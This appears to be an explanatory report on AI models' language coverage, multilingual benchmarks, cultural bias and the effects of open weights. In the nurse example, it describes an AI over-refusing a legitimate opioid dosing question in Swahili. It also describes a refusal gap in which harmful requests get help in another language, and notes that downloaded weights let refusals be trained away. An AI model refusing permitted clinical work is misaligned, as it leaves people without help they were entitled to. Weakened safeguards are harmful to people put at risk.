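# Language coverage, cultural bias and refusals in general-purpose AI models, and the effect of open weights

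## What does it mean for an AI model to serve a language?

A general-purpose AI model is a program that has learned from a very large collection of text, and often images and sound, and that people use for many different tasks. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen are examples. Most will answer in almost any widely written language. But the answer may be worse or more expensive in one language than in another, or may sound odd to local speakers, and sometimes a model refuses a request in one language that it grants in another.

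### How developers build a model

The Apertus family of models is a convenient example because its makers, ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS, publish almost every step of its development. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) describes the latest version and the one it was developed from.

Building a model starts with collecting text, most of it from the web. For the first Apertus models, this came to 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. A token is a piece of text that can be as small as one byte or as large as a whole word. The amount of text collected in each language depends on how much people have written in it online, and the culture the text reflects depends on who wrote it and what they wrote about.

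The tokenizer comes next. This program cuts text into tokens using a fixed list of pieces, about 131,000 in the first Apertus models. Its coverage of a language depends on how many of that language's words and word-parts are on the list.

Then the developer runs pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The model learns to predict the next token of the collected text as the training program slightly adjusts its parameters (billions of numbers) to improve its predictions. What the model learns about a language and its speakers' culture depends on their share of this text and on what the model can carry over from other languages, which researchers call cross-lingual transfer.

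After pretraining, a model can continue a text but is not very good at answering questions, so developers train it further on sample conversations and on judgements about which answers are better. This training includes safety tuning, which teaches the model which requests to decline and how to handle sensitive ones. The results depend on which languages the examples are in and on the culture of the people who decide what counts as dangerous or offensive. The Apertus team published its principles in a charter, while many developers keep at least some of theirs internal.

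At release, the last stage, the developer decides the model's price, the countries where it is available and the form in which people can get it. These choices determine which speakers can get access to the model at all.

### Languages with much text and languages with little

Researchers call a language high-resource or low-resource depending on how much digital text and how many tools it has, not on how many people speak it.

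The usual scale comes from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (2020). For each of nearly 2,500 languages, Joshi, Santy and colleagues counted Wikipedia pages and the labelled datasets listed in two large catalogues. Labelled datasets are collections that people have marked up for some task, such as sentences paired with their translations. The Wikipedia pages stood in for unlabelled text. When the researchers plotted one count against the other, the languages fell into six classes.

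| Class | Name | What the languages have | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | Virtually no data of either kind | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | Some plain text, almost no labelled data | 222 | 1.0 billion | Cherokee, Fijian, Bhojpuri |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | A small set of labelled datasets | 19 | 300 million | Zulu, Lao, Irish |
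| 3 | The Rising Stars | A strong web presence, too little labelled data | 28 | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Ukrainian, Hebrew |
| 4 | The Underdogs | Plenty of plain text, less labelled data than class 5 | 18 | 1.6 billion | Russian, Dutch, Korean |
| 5 | The Winners | Plenty of both | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Spanish, Japanese |

The term "low-resource" has no agreed cutoff. *Rethinking what Matters* (2025), a study of multilingual training methods, treats classes 0 to 2 as low, 3 and 4 as middle and only class 5 as high. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) puts most low-resource languages in classes 0 to 3. Afrikaans is the only African language it finds in class 3, and the others, including Swahili, are in lower classes.

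Joshi and colleagues have a good example of how far speakers and resources can come apart. Dutch had about 29 million native speakers and Somali about 18 million. Dutch had 2 million Wikipedia articles and Somali had 5,500. The two catalogues held 69 items with Dutch data and 2 with Somali. Somali has gained some ground since then: in December 2026 its Wikipedia had about 14,200 articles against 2.23 million in Dutch. That is still more than 150 to 1, for two languages whose speakers stood at less than 2 to 1. (Article counts flatter Dutch a little, since bots wrote many of its articles and some run to only a few lines.)

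Basque and Swahili are an even stranger pair. Basque has roughly 800,000 native speakers and is in class 4 in the language table of *SIB-200* (2023), a test set covering some 200 languages. Swahili is in class 2, although it has over 200 million speakers according to the United Nations' *World Kiswahili Language Day* page. Joshi and colleagues gave Swahili 18 million, most likely because they counted only native speakers.

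Languages are just as unevenly represented on the web as a whole. English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026). Bengali has some 242 million native speakers but less than 0.5% of web content, according to *Structural Silence* (Roy and Roy, 2026), a case study of the language.

The six classes are now more than six years old, and they always depended on which data catalogues were checked. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (Ranathunga and de Silva, 2022) repeated the classification and added the datasets on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data and models. This moved 87 languages into a different class, 84 of them into a higher one. Welsh went from class 1 to class 3, and Azerbaijani from class 1 to class 4.

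Still, the order of the Joshi classes holds up quite well. *ABAQUS* (Massoud and Ahmadi, 2026) scores 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 on six kinds of resource: text collections, models, tests, grammars, dictionaries and parallel text (the same text in two languages). When two languages are in different Joshi classes, the one in the higher class has the higher score 96% of the time. But scores vary widely within a class. Class 0 alone ranges from 0 to 60, and the classes account for only 61% of the variation in scores. Population doesn't fully explain the scores either. The rank correlation between number of speakers and score is 0.46, where 1 would mean the two orderings match perfectly and 0 would mean they are unrelated. Some of the mismatch comes from how data is labelled. Malay scores only 24 despite a listed population of about 250 million, because researchers file most of the relevant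 data under Indonesian.

A more basic complaint is that a language can lack more than data. Nigatu and colleagues (2024), in *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, read 150 papers that use the term and found that it could mean political and economic neglect, a shortage of experts or devices, missing data and tools, or communities having no say in what engineers build for them. Cherokee and Kalaallisut, the official language of Greenland, are both in class 1. Kalaallisut has about 50,000 speakers and the backing of a state. Cherokee is endangered, with about 2,000 speakers, but has better digital support. Measures that would help one of these languages may do little for the other. The classes are therefore a poor guide to what a language's speakers need, though they give a reasonable first guess about how much data it has.

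### Accepting a language and serving its speakers

A model accepts a language if someone can type a question in it and get a reply in it. This is a low bar. Since a token can be as small as one byte, a model can take in almost any script, and a developer can list a language as covered because some text in it turned up in the training data. Roy and Roy write that multilingual training coverage "does not guarantee multilingual competence". Massoud and Ahmadi credit the first Apertus models with 1,849 languages, which they call claimed coverage. Only 210 of the languages in their index appear in any of the nine multilingual tests they looked at, so those tests can't be used to check the claim for the others.

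A model serves the speakers of a language if they can use it for what they need, on roughly the same terms as English speakers. *Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025), a white paper from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that most large models perform worse outside English, are poorly attuned to local cultures, and are inaccessible to people in parts of the Global South. Refusals matter too, since a model that declines to answer is no use however well it handles the language. A model can therefore fall short for speakers in four ways: it can be less accurate, cost more and run more slowly, fit their culture poorly, or refuse inappropriately.

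### A nurse asks about a dose

Neema, an invented nurse at a rural clinic in Tanzania, is treating a feverish child who weighs twelve kilograms. She types a question in Swahili, asking how much of a syrup she should give and how often.

A model asked in Swahili for the dose of a syrup may give the wrong figure, even if it would have given the right one in English. It might confuse the amount per dose with the amount per day, or misread the syrup's strength. This loss of accuracy is hard for the user to notice, because a wrong dose in fluent Swahili looks the same as a correct one.

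Even if the dose is correct, a language that needs more tokens for the same content costs more and takes longer, because developers usually charge businesses by the token and a model produces its answer token by token. The token premium is the number of tokens a text needs in one language divided by the number its translation needs in English. If the premium for Swahili were 1.5 (a made-up figure), an exchange of 400 tokens in English would take 600 in Swahili. The clinic would pay 50% more, and Neema would wait about 50% longer.

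She also needs an internet connection, which tends to be scarcest in the places furthest from a doctor. Roy and Roy report that in Bangladesh 36.5% of people in rural areas use the internet, compared with 71.4% in towns, and that one duty on mobile data rose from 3% in 2016 to 23% in 2024.

An answer can fit a culture badly even when every word is right. Suppose Neema should give the medicine at eight in the morning, and the model writes *saa nane*, literally "hour eight". Swahili speakers count hours from sunrise, so eight in the morning is *saa mbili*, "hour two", and *saa nane* is two in the afternoon. The child would get the medicine six hours late. Most failures are milder, such as recommending a brand that no pharmacy in the district stocks, or a food for the child that nobody there eats. Researchers use the term cultural alignment for how closely a model's answers match those of people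 in a given society.

Suppose instead that the patient is an adult in severe pain and the drug is morphine. Safety tuning has made the model more likely to refuse questions about opioids, and it refuses this one, though it would have treated the same question in English as ordinary clinical work. Refusing a harmless request in this way is called over-refusal.

The opposite failure also matters. Someone who asks in Swahili how to poison a relative may get help that the model would have withheld in English. The refusal gap measures this difference as the refusal rate on harmful requests in English minus the rate on the same requests in another language. A model that refused 95 out of 100 harmful requests in English and 80 in Swahili would have a gap of 15 percentage points. Neema needs the model to answer her and refuse the poisoner, and a model that simply refused more or less often would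 fail at one of these.

The four losses can occur separately. A model can be accurate and cheap to use in Swahili but still tell the time the American way, and a single score for Swahili would not show this.

Neema could ask in English, if she knows it well enough, but the burden would then be on her. Roy and Roy cite an experiment with 294 university students, who learned less of the same material when it was presented in a foreign language without language support. A nurse with a patient waiting differs from a student, but it is hard to see why reading a dosing instruction in a second language would be any safer.

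### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

Who can repair these losses depends heavily on how the developer released the model. People can use a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a partner. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights (its trained parameters) and run them on their own machines, even if the developer has not published the data or code.

Fully open models go further. Xu and colleagues call for open weights, data, code, training recipes and values (the written principles that shape the model's behaviour). They concede that fully open models are increasingly rare and still less capable than the best open-weight ones. Access can also be conditional, since anyone who downloads the finished Apertus 1.5 models must first agree to an acceptable use policy.

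Downloadable weights matter because they let others continue training a model after its release. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone with the file, enough computing power and suitable text can adjust them further. For example, a Tanzanian university could train an open-weight model further on Swahili medical texts. This extra training is called continued pretraining, and the model it starts from is called the base model.

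The Apertus team built version 1.5 this way. It started with the weights of its earlier models, which had 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and trained the smaller one on about 4 trillion more tokens and the larger one on about 2 trillion. It also added entries to the tokenizer's vocabulary so that the models could take in images and sound. Although the team was reworking its own models, it publishes the results under a licence that lets outsiders do the same.

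With a closed model, the university could write better instructions or ask the developer to improve the model's Swahili. Some developers also sell limited further training, on their own servers and terms. The developer keeps the original weights and can change or withdraw the model.

A fully open model's training data is published, so people can examine it and count how much Swahili it contains. Someone who has only the weights can change how the model handles Swahili but has to guess how much Swahili it was trained on and who wrote it.

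The changes may not be good ones. A university can use this access to correct the doses, but somebody else can use it to train the refusals away. Running a model also takes hardware, but Roy and Roy point out that compression methods have made it increasingly practical to run models offline on ordinary consumer machines. Neema's clinic could use a small model on a laptop, which would still work when the network is down.

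## How is performance across languages measured?

Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, to measure how well a model handles a language. Most of the big multilingual benchmarks are multiple choice with four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. A program can mark the answers by comparing letters, but getting the questions is harder. A team can translate an English test, which gives every language the same questions, or collect questions that people wrote in each language for their own purposes.

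### Translating an English test

The test usually translated is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), an English test from 2020 with about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. In September 2024 OpenAI released a multilingual version, MMMLU. According to Makaryan (2024), in *Testing AI Performance in Multiple Languages*, professional translators put the questions into 14 languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba as well as French and Chinese.

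A few months later, *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) raised the number of languages to 42, including English. The team first translated the whole test with Google Translate rather than a language model, because models tend to favour text they wrote themselves, which could have skewed the results. People then corrected part of the output, with paid professionals working on Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish, and volunteers on eleven other languages. For another ten, the team used OpenAI's human translations. The remaining sixteen have only the machine translation.

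Those sixteen include 8 of the 13 languages that Singh and colleagues class as low-resource, such as Hausa, Somali and Nepali, but only 3 of the 17 high-resource languages other than English. Even in the languages that volunteers worked on, they edited an average of only 362 of the 14,042 questions per language. The other 97% or so are unchanged Google Translate output, either because a volunteer approved them or because nobody checked them. A low score in Somali on this test could therefore result from the model's poor Somali or from poor translation.

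Global MMLU Lite is a shorter version of Global MMLU that native speakers have verified in 23 languages, according to Cohere's *Global MMLU* page. *Building a European Multilingual Evaluation Dataset* (2026) describes a slower method, in which the European Commission's translation department and translation students adapt MMLU to 11 European languages.

### The audit of MMLU

Even when translated perfectly, a question about American law still tests knowledge of American law. To find out how common such questions are in MMLU, Singh and colleagues drew 50 questions from each of its 57 subjects and had 200 reviewers assess them, with at least three reviewers per question. The team labelled a question culturally sensitive if at least half of its reviewers thought that answering it required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect of English. They gave this label to 792 of the 2,850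 questions, or 28%.

Most of this knowledge is Western. Among the questions that depend on geography, 84.9% are about North America or Europe, including 64.5% about North America alone. Of the questions tied to a culture, 86.5% concern Western culture, mostly that of the United States, while 4% concern South Asia and 1.1% Africa. The 28% figure comes from a sample with equal numbers of questions from every subject. Professional law has many more questions than most subjects in the full test, so the share there may well be higher.

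The share of culturally sensitive questions also varies by subject. It is 68% in the humanities and about 3% in science and mathematics. Every sampled question in Moral Scenarios counted as culturally sensitive because the instructions refer to moral standards in the US, while none in Clinical Knowledge did.

The reviewers behind that last result could judge only the questions they were shown, so it doesn't tell us whether a medical test in Swahili leaves out important topics. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of tuberculosis, which is common in India and much rarer in the West. A health test translated from English may barely cover it, although Indian users will ask about it.

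Singh and colleagues also checked whether cultural content changes how models rank. They ranked 14 models on the whole sample, then again on the culturally sensitive questions and on the rest. The models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are from 2024, so the rankings themselves are out of date. Compared with the ranking on the whole sample, an average of 3.4 models per language changed rank on the questions without cultural content, by 3.7 places in total. On the culturally sensitive questions, an average of 5.7 models changed rank, by 7.3 places in total.

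Culture is only one possible cause of this difference. Questions without cultural content make up 72% of the sample, so a ranking based on them will resemble the ranking on the full sample. The humanities also supply 56% of the culturally sensitive questions and 10% of the others, so a model that was good at philosophy and poor at physics would move up the ranking on the sensitive questions even if it had no special knowledge of America.

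### Collecting questions locally

The alternative is to use tests that a country already gives its own people. *INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) contains 197,243 questions in 44 languages from 52 countries. Some come from school and university exams, others from licensing exams for lawyers, doctors or drivers. Nearly 40% of the questions were taken from tests that others had already published, such as the Arabic, Chinese and Turkish counterparts of MMLU. Native speakers checked the rest against the original exam papers.

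Questions from local exams don't always test local knowledge. A physics question, for example, has the same answer in Greece and Korea. The team classed 34.4% of the questions as independent of region and the rest as dependent on it to some degree. This split is rough because the team labelled whole exams rather than single questions, and because the largest regional group is a catch-all for subjects such as business, where practice may differ between countries.

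*MILU* (Verma, Khan and colleagues, 2024) is a similar benchmark for India, with 79,617 questions in ten Indian languages and English, taken from more than 1,500 exams. For example, it has a question about a sitar and one about a decision by the state government of Maharashtra, while the comparable MMLU questions are about the sound of a guitar string and *Marbury v. Madison*, an 1803 US Supreme Court case.

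MILU also includes translated questions. Where the team had fewer than 100 questions for a subject in a given language, it used GPT-4o to translate some from the English part of the test. Translated questions make up 25% of the whole test, but the share is under 1% in Hindi, 69% in Odia, 78% in Malayalam and 83% in Punjabi. The content still suits India because the questions come from Indian exams, but a Punjabi score mostly measures performance on machine-translated text. GPT-4o scored highest of the models tested in 2024, and the scores by language don't suggest that it benefited from having translated the questions. It led Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro by about 8 points both in Punjabi, where most questions were translated, and in Hindi, where almost none were.

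The newest of these tests is much broader. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, extended the exam method to 91 languages, 32 of them African. They sorted the questions into four types:

- questions with the same answer everywhere, as in mathematics
- questions whose answer depends on the country, such as the voting age
- widely documented facts about a place
- facts that people record mainly in local sources, such as those about regional cooking

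They also paired each question with an English translation, which helps separate two kinds of failure. If a model gets a question about Ghanaian history wrong in Ewe but right in English, it has the fact but handles Ewe poorly. If it gets both versions wrong, it probably lacks the fact. GPT-5.5 did the sorting and the translating. On a sample of questions, its labels agreed with those of human annotators 76% of the time. Nobody has checked all the translations.

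| Test | Languages | Questions | Source | Role of translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMLU | 14 | About 14,000 per language | MMLU | Professionals translated everything |
| Global MMLU | 42, with English | 14,042 per language | MMLU | Google Translate, with some human work in 25 languages |
| INCLUDE | 44 | 197,243 in all | Local exams | None |
| MILU | 11, with English | 79,617 in all | Indian exams | GPT-4o translated a quarter |
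| INCLUDE-2.0 | 91 | Over 220,000 in all | Local exams | GPT-5.5 made the English copies |

(Romanou, Grandury and colleagues list MMMLU as machine-translated. That looks like a slip, since both Makaryan and Singh and colleagues describe it as the work of professional human translators.)

### What an average leaves out

Developers often summarize a multilingual test by averaging the scores across all languages, which can hide poor results in a few of them. For example, if a model averages 94% over 42 languages and scores 95% in 39 of them, its average in the other three is only 81%. In those three it gets an average of 19% of the questions wrong, nearly four times the 5% error rate in the other 39, but the overall average is only one point below 95%.

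The score for one of the three languages could be much lower than 81%, since scores of 90%, 90% and 63% would give the same average. The developer could also raise the headline figure to 95% by leaving all three languages out of the test.

Even an average for low-resource languages alone is a poor guide to any one of them. Singh and colleagues found that, on questions without cultural content, the scores of 2024 models varied about twice as much among low-resource languages as among high-resource ones (a standard deviation of 6.4 points compared with 3.2).

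Rankings of models have a similar weakness. When Romanou and colleagues tested models on INCLUDE-2.0, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest average but came second or lower in 36 of the 91 languages. Its gap to the top model was statistically significant in only 8 of those 36, so the overall ranking is a reasonable first guess at how models compare in a given language. It is least reliable for languages like Oromo, Maithili and Ewe, where the order of the models differs most from the overall one.

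Even a score for a single language can be too coarse if several countries share it. Asking in Spanish instead of English helped the models more on questions about Costa Rica, Cuba and Bolivia than the average for Spanish-speaking countries, and less on questions about Panama and Uruguay.

### How a score can go wrong

Translators can spoil a test question without making an obvious mistake. German normally has one word, *Geschwindigkeit*, for both "speed" and "velocity", so a physics question that offers both as answers may end up with two identical options. A model that could answer the original question correctly can then lose the point. Translations also tend to keep traces of English wording, which researchers call translationese. These traces might make a test easier for a model trained mostly on English, while revealing little about how well it handles text as local people write it.

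Translating questions into English may also lower scores. On the regional questions in INCLUDE-2.0, the four leading closed models scored 4.3 to 9.7 points lower in English than in the original language. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a model recalls a fact more easily in the language most relevant to that fact, but they don't rule out poor translation as the cause.

Scores can also depend on the language of the instructions around a question. Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues tested Aya Expanse 8B, a small multilingual model from 2024, on a subset of INCLUDE. It scored 37.2% when the instructions were in the same language as the questions and 46.0% when they were in English. GPT-4o scored only about a point higher with instructions in the language of the questions. Two teams can therefore publish quite different scores for the same model on the same test.

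Test questions and their answers can also leak into the text that a model learns from. The model can then repeat the answers from memory, and its score no longer shows what it could work out. A leak in English may be enough to spoil a translated test, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers. Most multilingual tests are translations of older English ones, and a model may carry over what it memorised. Such leaks are hard to find, because searching the training data for a question in Telugu, for example, won't turn up the English original. Questions from local exams can leak too. Verma and colleagues took theirs from websites that offer old exam papers, which developers' web crawlers can also reach.

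Multiple-choice tests also don't show whether a model can write a usable answer. Having people grade written answers is slow and expensive, so developers often use another model, which may itself be weak in the language. The Frontier Model Forum cites joint tests led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, in which government bodies from several countries translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages to check models' safeguards. The AI graders' verdicts differed materially from those of human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. Japanese is in the top class of the Joshi scale, so AI graders can be unreliable even in a language with plenty of data.

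Grader errors can distort comparisons between languages. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly in both English and Telugu. The grader recognises every correct answer, but it also accepts 5% of the wrong ones in English and 30% in Telugu. The model then scores 70 + 0.05 × 30 = 71.5% in English and 70 + 0.30 × 30 = 79% in Telugu, and the whole difference comes from the grader. A grader that was too harsh in Telugu would make the model look worse there. The Forum therefore advises developers to check their graders separately for each language before relying on them.

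### Languages without a test

Most languages have no benchmark score. Even INCLUDE-2.0 covers only 91 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. Bhatia and colleagues cite a Microsoft Research survey reporting that many languages with millions of speakers appear in just one benchmark.

Both ways of building a test are difficult for languages with few exams or little written text. Researchers can collect exam questions only where schools or licensing authorities set exams in the language, and many languages have no such exams. Translating questions takes skilled translators, and machine translation tends to be worst for languages with the least text to learn from. Even Punjabi, which has tens of millions of speakers in India, had too few exam questions, so Verma and colleagues had to use translations for most of the Punjabi part of MILU.

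### Who has to report results?

Developers mostly decide for themselves which languages to test and which scores to publish. In February 2026, at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced two public commitments by some developers, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. One concerns data on how people use AI. The other is titled "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations", according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*.

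Vaishnaw says the aim is for AI to work well whatever the user's language or country, with particular attention to the Global South, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026). Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* reports that the companies are to work with governments and local groups on datasets, benchmarks and expertise for under-represented languages and cultures.

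The Asia Group's *India's AI Trajectory* (2026), a consultancy's summary of the summit, names eleven signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket. The list may be incomplete, since the minister called twelve leaders onto the stage. It includes no Chinese developers, such as the makers of Qwen.

The commitments are voluntary, according to both the minister and Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The Asia Group expects companies to report their progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, in which developers describe their own practices. The only deadline the group mentions is the next AI summit, for the data on AI use.

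Bhatia and colleagues, who work for civil-society groups and universities in the United States, Europe and India, call the multilingual commitment a massive step forward but worry that it will become a box-checking exercise. They want outsiders to run tests independently of the companies. Some companies give researchers access to their models but choose which researchers get it. When a company tests its own models, Bhatia and colleagues want it to publish detailed results periodically and tell the communities it consulted what it has improved.

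They also want tests that match the actual use. For example, a health service in the Philippines that plans to give reproductive health advice in Tagalog would learn little from a general Tagalog score. It needs test questions on that subject that account for the social barriers its patients face.

Some of the follow-up is about how to test. Around the time of the summit, Anthropic announced work on locally relevant tests with Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI. In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, to which several signatories belong, cited the commitments and advised developers to report safety results by language, and where relevant by dialect or script, instead of as a single score. Its guide includes no model scores. University researchers produced the 91-language comparison of November 2026, with partial funding from Google.org, the charitable arm of one signatory.

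## Which languages do current models handle well?

The best models of late 2026 do almost as well on exam questions in many other languages as in English. They do worse at writing in smaller languages and at tasks with many steps, and most of the world's languages have no published scores for either.

### African languages in 2024

A few years ago the gap was wide even on easy questions. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports results on ARC-Easy, a test of grade-school science that the company and outside researchers translated into five African languages. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, scored 80.3% in English and 6.1% in Amharic, which has about 32 million native speakers, mostly in Ethiopia. The Amharic score is far below the roughly 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that the model often failed to pick any option.

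| Language | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80.3% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Swahili | 62.1% | 83.5% | 86.5% |
| Hausa | 26.1% | 28.8% | 75.4% |
| Amharic | 6.1% | 27.4% | 71.4% |
| Northern Sotho | 26.9% | 30.0% | 70.0% |
| Yoruba | 27.3% | 31.7% | 65.8% |

GPT-4 already came within about six points of its English score in Swahili, but it scored barely above random guessing in Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho and Yoruba.

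GPT-4o narrowed the gap with English in all five languages on this test, as OpenAI wrote. OpenAI also claimed this for a translation of TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, but the card's own figures contradict that. Scores in Yoruba and Swahili improved between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, but English scores improved more, so the gap grew from 25.3 to 30.3 points in Yoruba and from 13.6 to 17.0 in Swahili.

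*AfroBench* (2023), later extended to GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, covers many more languages (64, all African) and 15 kinds of task. It also showed a large gap with English, though the gap was smaller for those two closed models. All the general-purpose models did worse than models trained for the particular task. These results are also out of date now.

### What the averages show in 2026

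Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, averages 94.0% on Global MMLU, the translated exam in 42 languages, and 93.0% on MILU, the Indian exams in 11 languages. Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, averages 89.0% and 89.3%. The 42 languages include Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba, and a model could hardly average 94% if it still scored at 2023 levels in all four.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, released in June, reports scores of 93.2% on Global MMLU, 92.9% on MILU and 90.5% on INCLUDE, the collection of local exams in 44 languages. INCLUDE is the only one of the three with no translated questions, and the model scored lowest on it. This doesn't prove that translated tests overstate the model's ability, because INCLUDE's questions may be harder. The September card doesn't report an INCLUDE score.

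Both cards give averages without scores for individual languages. The June card states that "Output quality varies by language" but does not list the languages in which quality is lower. OpenAI has sometimes published less. Its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking reports no multilingual results, according to *OMNILINGUALGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026). Users mostly have to rely on third-party tests for scores by language.

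### Medicine in nine languages

One such test is *HealMed* (2026), which contains 1,000 medical items in each of nine languages. Two medical experts fluent in English and the target language reviewed every translation. Fourteen models answered multiple-choice questions and judged whether one medical statement followed from another. Ten of them also wrote answers to open questions, which an AI grader scored from 1 to 5.

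| Language | Average accuracy lost compared with English | Written answers scoring below 3 |
|---|---|---|
| English | None | 10.3% |
| German, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese, Chinese | 2.1 to 6.5 points | 17.4% |
| Thai | 5.9 points | 22.8% |
| Swahili | 15.4 points | 47.2% |
| Zulu | 28.9 points | 59.7% |

On the exam-style questions, models did about as well in Thai as in Japanese and Chinese, though the team counted Thai as a lower-resource language. They did far worse in Swahili and Zulu.

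However, these averages combine models with very different results. The five closed models, which include GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, had the highest accuracy overall. They scored only 1.9 to 5.5 points lower in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in the other six languages. Their averages in those three languages ranged from 79% to 84%, while no other model scored above 60%. Several of the other models, such as Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5, date from 2024, so some of the gap is due to their age.

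The choice of model matters much more to a Zulu speaker than to an English speaker, because scores for the middle half of the models spanned 44.4 points in Zulu and 8.5 in English. Choosing a model built for medicine doesn't solve the problem, since the three medical models lost between 13.6 and 20.8 points in the lower-resource languages.

Half of the written answers in Swahili had problems with medical terms, 40% had major fluency problems, and 17% were in the wrong language or mixed two languages. In Zulu the figures were 64%, 53% and 31%. Eight of the ten models were open-weight or medical models, so these percentages mostly describe the weaker models. GPT-5.4 averaged 4.35 out of 5 in Thai, Swahili and Zulu, and 4.31 in the other languages.

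That result depends on the AI grader. In *HealMed*, models scored lower on the expert-reviewed questions than on the original machine translations in 18 of 24 combinations of language and dataset. *HealMed* suggests that the grader may favour the literal wording of machine translation. If so, its scores don't reliably show whether a Zulu-speaking patient would find an answer natural or clear.

Refusals were rare. GPT-4o, the 2024 model, declined 6 of 400 open questions in Swahili and 8 of 400 in Zulu but none in English. GPT-5.4 declined one in Portuguese and one in Japanese, and Gemini 3 Flash declined none. For Neema, the nurse asking in Swahili about a dose, refusal by a recent closed model looks like a smaller risk than a wrong answer. But the team didn't design these questions to provoke refusals, so the low rates may not hold for subjects such as opioids.

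### Mathematics and common sense

*PluraMath* (Hämmerl, Dementieva and colleagues, 2026) tests mathematics in 18 languages that earlier tests had neglected, ranging from Hindi to Lower Sorbian, a Slavic language with about 7,000 native speakers in eastern Germany. Each language has the same 500 problems, from school to Olympiad level, and native speakers with degrees in mathematics or computer science checked the translations. The study found a persistent performance gap between these languages and four high-resource ones across 27 models.

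They also tried to close the gap, either by telling the model to reason in English about a problem in the target language or by first translating the problem back into a high-resource language. Neither method helped much. The models that did best were generally those that were good at following instructions, while translation skill was only weakly related to scores. This makes it less likely that the models could do the mathematics but misunderstood the question, although errors in the back-translation could also have kept scores down.

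The test conditions may have widened the gap. Hämmerl and colleagues limited each response to about 2,000 tokens, which is tight for an Olympiad problem. They found that the same problems took notably more tokens in Hindi, Odia and Amharic than in languages with Latin or Cyrillic script. A model reasoning in Amharic could reach the limit on a problem that it would have finished in English.

*Global PIQA* (2025) tests everyday common sense in 141 language varieties. More than 350 researchers from over 65 countries wrote the test by hand. One part has the same culturally neutral questions in 131 of the varieties, so models' scores can be compared directly across languages. The best models did well overall, but the accuracy gap between languages reached 68%.

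This figure describes the extremes, and a few languages with very low scores could be enough to produce it. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the impression given by an average of 94%. The tests differ in their content, the age of the models tested and the choice of languages. Global PIQA covers about three times as many languages as Global MMLU, and most of the additional ones are smaller.

### Is English always ahead?

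Moskvina and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages*, took an English test of how well models understand short scenarios and adapted it into 11 other languages. The three models they tested did better in several Romance languages than in English, which most studies treat as the standard that other languages fall short of. The models did worse than people in all twelve languages.

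They cite a similar result from Kim and colleagues, whose study of 26 languages found that models retrieved information from long texts more accurately in Romance languages, Polish and Russian than in English. When Kim and colleagues matched the texts by amount of content instead of by number of tokens, Slavic languages overtook Romance ones, so the ranking depends partly on how text length is measured.

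These results are a good reason not to assume that models perform best in English. They are much weaker evidence about small languages, because the major Romance languages have plenty of training text. An adapted question can also be easier than the original. For example, Spanish verb endings and grammatical gender can show who did what in a sentence that is ambiguous in English.

On other tasks, models usually score slightly higher in English. The *HealMed* models averaged 2.1 to 3.8 points lower in German, Spanish and Portuguese than in English. Reading performance is therefore probably similar in English and the larger Romance languages, with the highest-scoring language varying by test. Moskvina and colleagues tested only three models on one kind of task, which is too little to establish that Romance languages have a general advantage.

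### Agents that work in other languages

An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, using software such as email or a calendar. Caciolai and colleagues at Meta translated an English test of agents into ten languages: Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. Each task takes place on a simulated phone full of invented messages and appointments. A program compares the agent's actions with those the task required, and an AI grader checks any text the agent wrote.

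All seven models did worse outside English. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 82.7% of the tasks in English and an average of 73.6% in the other languages. GPT-5.4 solved 68.4% and 58.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.2% and 53.4%. A small open-weight Qwen model had the largest gap, at 18.4 points. Newer versions of the three closed models have since come out.

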